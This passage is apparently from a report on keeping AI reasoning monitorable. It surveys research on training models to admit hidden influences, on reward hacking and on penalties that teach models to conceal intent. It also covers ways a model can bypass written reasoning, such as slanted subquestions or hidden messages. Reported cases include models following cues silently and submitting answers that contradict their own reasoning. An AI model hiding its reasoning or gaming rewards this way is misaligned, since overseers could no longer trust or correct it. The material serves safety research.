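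How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. An overseer who wants to stop an agent from deleting a file only needs to predict the deletion, but one who wants to find out whether a medical model is using a patient's sex improperly needs to know the reason for the model's output. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, shows that some mutual information between the text and the output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because a monitor may fail to extract the information or may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

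This training rewards the model for writing informative text, and the habit remains after the rewards stop. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. Later training that penalizes every token could presumably undo them.

### Teaching models to admit influences

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a model to report the reason for an answer directly. Their method, verbalization fine-tuning, starts with multiple-choice questions that contain a cue to a wrong answer, such as a black square next to it. When the cue changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but the model didn't mention it, they took the reasoning Llama had written for the same question without the cue. A stronger model then edited this reasoning as little as possible so that it gave the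 cued answer and named the cue as the reason. They trained Llama on the edited texts, along with examples where the cue had made no difference.

After the fine-tuning, Turpin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Llama for choosing the wrong answers that the cues pointed to, as a flawed scoring system might. They did the same with a copy that had no preparatory training and another that they had first trained to ignore cues. All three ended up following the cues at least 99% of the time, measured on five kinds of cue that had not appeared in the fine-tuning.

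| Preparation | Mentions the cue, before reinforcement learning | Mentions the cue, afterwards | Follows the cue without saying so, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Training to admit influences | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The habit therefore transferred to cues the model was not trained on, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. The reward did not depend on admissions, but text that discusses the cue leads naturally to the cued answer. Once some of the model's attempts contained admissions, training could reinforce them along with the answer.

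Those five cues did appear in the reinforcement learning. In a stricter test, Turpin and colleagues left three cues out of both stages. The model still learned to follow these cues most of the time, and it mentioned them in 74% of those cases. It followed a cue without mentioning it in 15% of its responses, compared with 63% for the unprepared copy. All the cues were fairly similar, though, and Turpin and colleagues expect the method to work less well for influences that are unusual or hard to describe.

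Before reinforcement learning, training the model to ignore cues worked better than training it to admit their influence. After the first kind of training, 2.5% of responses followed a cue without saying so, compared with 6% after the second. Developers should therefore prefer training a model to ignore cues if they can be sure that later training will never reward following them. Training it to admit their influence works better when the scoring has flaws that nobody has noticed.

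Admissions also lose their value if a model makes them regardless of what influenced it. Before reinforcement learning, the model avoided false admissions 97% of the time on the unfamiliar cues. By the end of training, it admitted to an influence almost every time. This was accurate in an environment where it nearly always followed the cue, but would be misleading elsewhere. Its admissions also became less informative. Earlier ones often named both the cued answer and the one the evidence supported, while later ones mostly just noted that there was a hint. On ordinary questions, the model sometimes claimed to be biased towards one of the first options, and this bias could have been real or invented.

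Accuracy on questions without cues was slightly lower after training, at 70% compared with 73% for the original model. Turpin and colleagues see a greater danger in complex tasks, where a model trained to discuss ways of cheating may find some it would otherwise have missed. The training also doesn't change how much the model needs the text. Llama could follow these cues without writing anything, so it admits to using them only out of habit.

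### Gains from ordinary reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning sometimes makes reasoning easier to monitor even when the reward depends only on correct answers and format. OpenAI saw this early in its two large training runs. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) investigated when this happens by training two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on different kinds of task. They mostly used hints to test whether a monitor could tell what had influenced an answer, and scored the monitor as OpenAI does, on a scale from 0 to 1.

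| Training tasks | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early, though the table exaggerates this. The first column uses the highest score in the period, which is inflated by some lucky measurements, and the second shows only improvement beyond that peak. The gain clearly depended on the kind of task, and training on science made the larger model slightly harder to monitor on science questions.

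Training on instruction-following tasks last also helped. Xiong and colleagues took models trained on the other three kinds of task and gave them 600 more steps of instruction following. The best score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for the larger model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller one, though some of this may be due to the extra training. The method adds little work for a developer who would train on such tasks anyway, but it could also give models more control over their reasoning, which would be a drawback. Practice at following instructions is one possible reason why recent models have more of this control, so a developer would need to measure it as well.

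More capable models were not consistently easier to monitor. Training on very hard tasks made models almost no easier to monitor, and allowing longer reasoning during training could make them harder to monitor even when performance improved.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. Monitorability rose as responses became less varied and as the models attended more to the prompt while writing their reasoning and answers. It often fell when the answer attended more to the reasoning. The models seem to have become better at mentioning what was in the prompt, including hints, without relying more on what they wrote, though attention patterns are only indirect evidence for this. This change also differs from the goal of mutual-information training, because reasoning can't make an output more predictable if the output never varies.

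### Making the answer depend on the text

In all these methods, the network still has access to the whole prompt when it produces its answer and can ignore what it has written. Anwar and colleagues collected published cases in which models did so. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly reached the fraction 27903/32768 in a competition problem, but when it had to add the numerator and denominator, it wrote 27903 + 32768 = 237. The correct sum is 60,671, but 237 was the official answer, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model had memorized it. In another, OpenAI's o3 solved ten questions correctly in its reasoning, then submitted only five answers and changed two of them to wrong ones.

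A developer can rule out such jumps by computing the final answer from the written steps alone. According to Turpin and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues (2023) had a language model translate a question into symbolic steps, which a conventional program then carried out. On the competition problem, such a program would have followed the written steps to 60,671, which is wrong. The design therefore gives up whatever accuracy a model gains from knowledge it doesn't write down.

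Another approach is to split the question into subquestions, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) reported makes a model's reasoning more faithful. In a strict version, the model answers each subquestion without seeing the original question or the other subquestions. To find the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, it would first answer how old Tesla was when he died. A fresh copy of the model would then be asked only which element has atomic number 86. That copy's prompt doesn't mention Tesla, so the written 86 is the only connection between the two steps. A professor's opinion in the original prompt wouldn't reach the second copy either. The method takes extra runs of the model and produces errors when a subquestion makes sense only in context.

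Both designs make the text necessary, even for a model that could have answered directly. But something has to write the steps or the subquestions, and at that stage the model sees everything. It can bypass the text in several ways:

- It can work out the answer internally and write a program whose only line prints that answer. The program does determine the output, but it explains nothing.
- It can choose subquestions that favour the answer it already prefers. A model swayed by the professor might ask only about the strengths of option A.
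- It can put information into the wording of a subquestion that the next copy picks up and a human reader doesn't.

An overseer can easily spot the one-line program, but a slanted choice of subquestions is harder to see. The thyroid experiment suggests how much influence can go unnoticed in the written reasoning, since the patient's sex affected the diagnosis mostly by changing what the model wrote. A second model that saw only that reasoning would therefore have passed on most of the effect, without any mention of the patient's sex.

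### Paying for more text

A developer can also make a model write more by giving it less capacity to work internally. OpenAI used this idea when it compared a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. Pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold across the series of models, and OpenAI matched them by their average results in science, mathematics and programming.

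The smaller model tended to be easier to monitor but used more computation. If a developer spent that computation on letting the larger model reason for longer, the larger model would become somewhat more capable but would be harder to monitor than the smaller one. OpenAI did not count the extra waiting time, which could rule out the smaller model for some products. It also tested the models on the kinds of tasks they had trained on, so the smaller model might fall further behind on unfamiliar ones.

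Of the methods tested on whole models, replacing a larger model with a smaller one comes closest to changing how much a model needs to write out its reasoning, because the smaller network can do less in each pass. The most capable model available can't serve as the smaller replacement, and a company that deploys a smaller model instead gives up part of its competitive lead.

Asking the model about its work afterwards takes less compute. OpenAI kept the prompt, reasoning and answer in place, added a question such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and gave the monitor the reasoning the model wrote in response. Averaged over four of OpenAI's reasoning models, this made monitoring more accurate, especially when the models had reasoned only briefly the first time. Asking the same question repeatedly helped further. Accuracy improved less when the monitor saw only the model's reply, so the models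 revealed more in their new reasoning than in their replies.

Developers can reserve this questioning for suspicious runs. A monitor with the accuracy that METR measured would flag about 3,900 of 100,000 runs if 100 of them involved misconduct. Assuming each follow-up takes 1,000 tokens, questioning the model about every flagged run would add an average of 39 tokens per run across all 100,000. This might clear up many of the false alarms, but it would not catch misconduct that the monitor missed.

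OpenAI calls these results preliminary. A model's account of its work may also be a reconstruction, even though it still has access to the stored activations from its earlier reasoning. A model that had learned to leave something out of its reasoning might also leave it out when asked about it. Follow-up questions make a model write more when they are asked, but they don't change how much it needs to reason in visible text or how much it usually does.

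Developers can also give the monitor more compute. In OpenAI's tests, monitors did better when they reasoned for longer, and the extra reasoning helped more when they could read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers.

### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

*Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that monitoring models' reasoning will probably never be easier than it is now, however hard developers try. If so, avoiding changes that make monitoring harder matters more than trying to make it easier. The most widely accepted precaution is not to reward or punish a model for the content of its chain-of-thought.

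OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* describes an experiment in which models often wrote about cheating before they did it. Penalising these thoughts didn't stop most of the misbehaviour, and the models learned to hide their intentions. Google's run had a similar result, with cheating increasing while mentions of it became rarer. A penalty on the text discourages models from writing about cheating, and they can usually learn to leave it out of the text more easily than they can learn not to cheat.

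The rule has proved difficult to follow. In 2026, OpenAI discovered through a new automated check that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during some of their reinforcement learning. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept the rule.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts this. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying the affected models, leaving a chance of about 3% that the training had taught them not to mention things like a desire for power. Ordinary tests would have trouble detecting that because they measure whether a monitor can recognize behaviour that the testers know about. They can't score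 a goal that a model has neither acted on nor written down.

The results of OpenAI's accident and Google's experiment seem to conflict on how harmful grading is. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes the same inconsistency in earlier research and tries to identify which features of training explain it. One plausible feature is whether the penalized text helps the model earn its reward. If thinking about a loophole leads to a high score but mentioning it is penalized, training favours models that use the loophole without mentioning it. If the grading concerns something unrelated to the task, the model can satisfy it without hiding anything.

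Mutual-information training appears to break this rule, since it rewards the reasoning text directly. But it rewards an open plan to cheat as much as an honest one, provided that the model then does what it wrote, so it is much less likely to teach concealment than a penalty on bad thoughts. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their objective guarantees this. They did check one warning sign, the model's control over its reasoning, and found no meaningful increase on science questions after adjusting for length.

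In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends that developers by default avoid training reasoning to "look nice". It accepts that rewarding good individual steps may sometimes be worth making the reasoning harder to monitor. It also declines to recommend publishing raw reasoning, because public attention would create pressure to clean it up.

Leaving the reasoning ungraded helps preserve a model's existing habit of reasoning in visible text by removing one pressure against it. The model may still write less if it can do more of the reasoning internally.

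### Disclosing and limiting depth

Design decisions more directly affect how much a model needs to write out its reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to track and report the opaque serial depth of their models, alongside direct tests of monitorability. Disclosure would have few drawbacks beyond revealing something about the design to competitors.

A shallow model trained on a deeper model's text might pick up skills it could not have developed by itself, such as hiding messages in ordinary sentences. Hidden reasoning could spread this way without being apparent from the shallow model's depth, so Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers also say whether and how they use deep models to train others.

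The Frontier Model Forum goes beyond disclosure and recommends that developers prefer designs that need text for long chains of reasoning, other things being equal, until researchers can learn as much from a model's activations as from its text. It also suggests that a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. These proposals amount to a cap on reasoning outside the text, but they don't set a number. Setting one would require agreement on how to count, since the three published figures for the smallest Gemma model range from 1,954 to 5,728.

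A cap on depth would do most to prevent a move to latent reasoning, which can multiply depth a thousandfold. It would do little about models that make better use of their existing layers. GPT-6 Astra can do far more than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, yet OpenAI puts its depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so a cap at twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed it.
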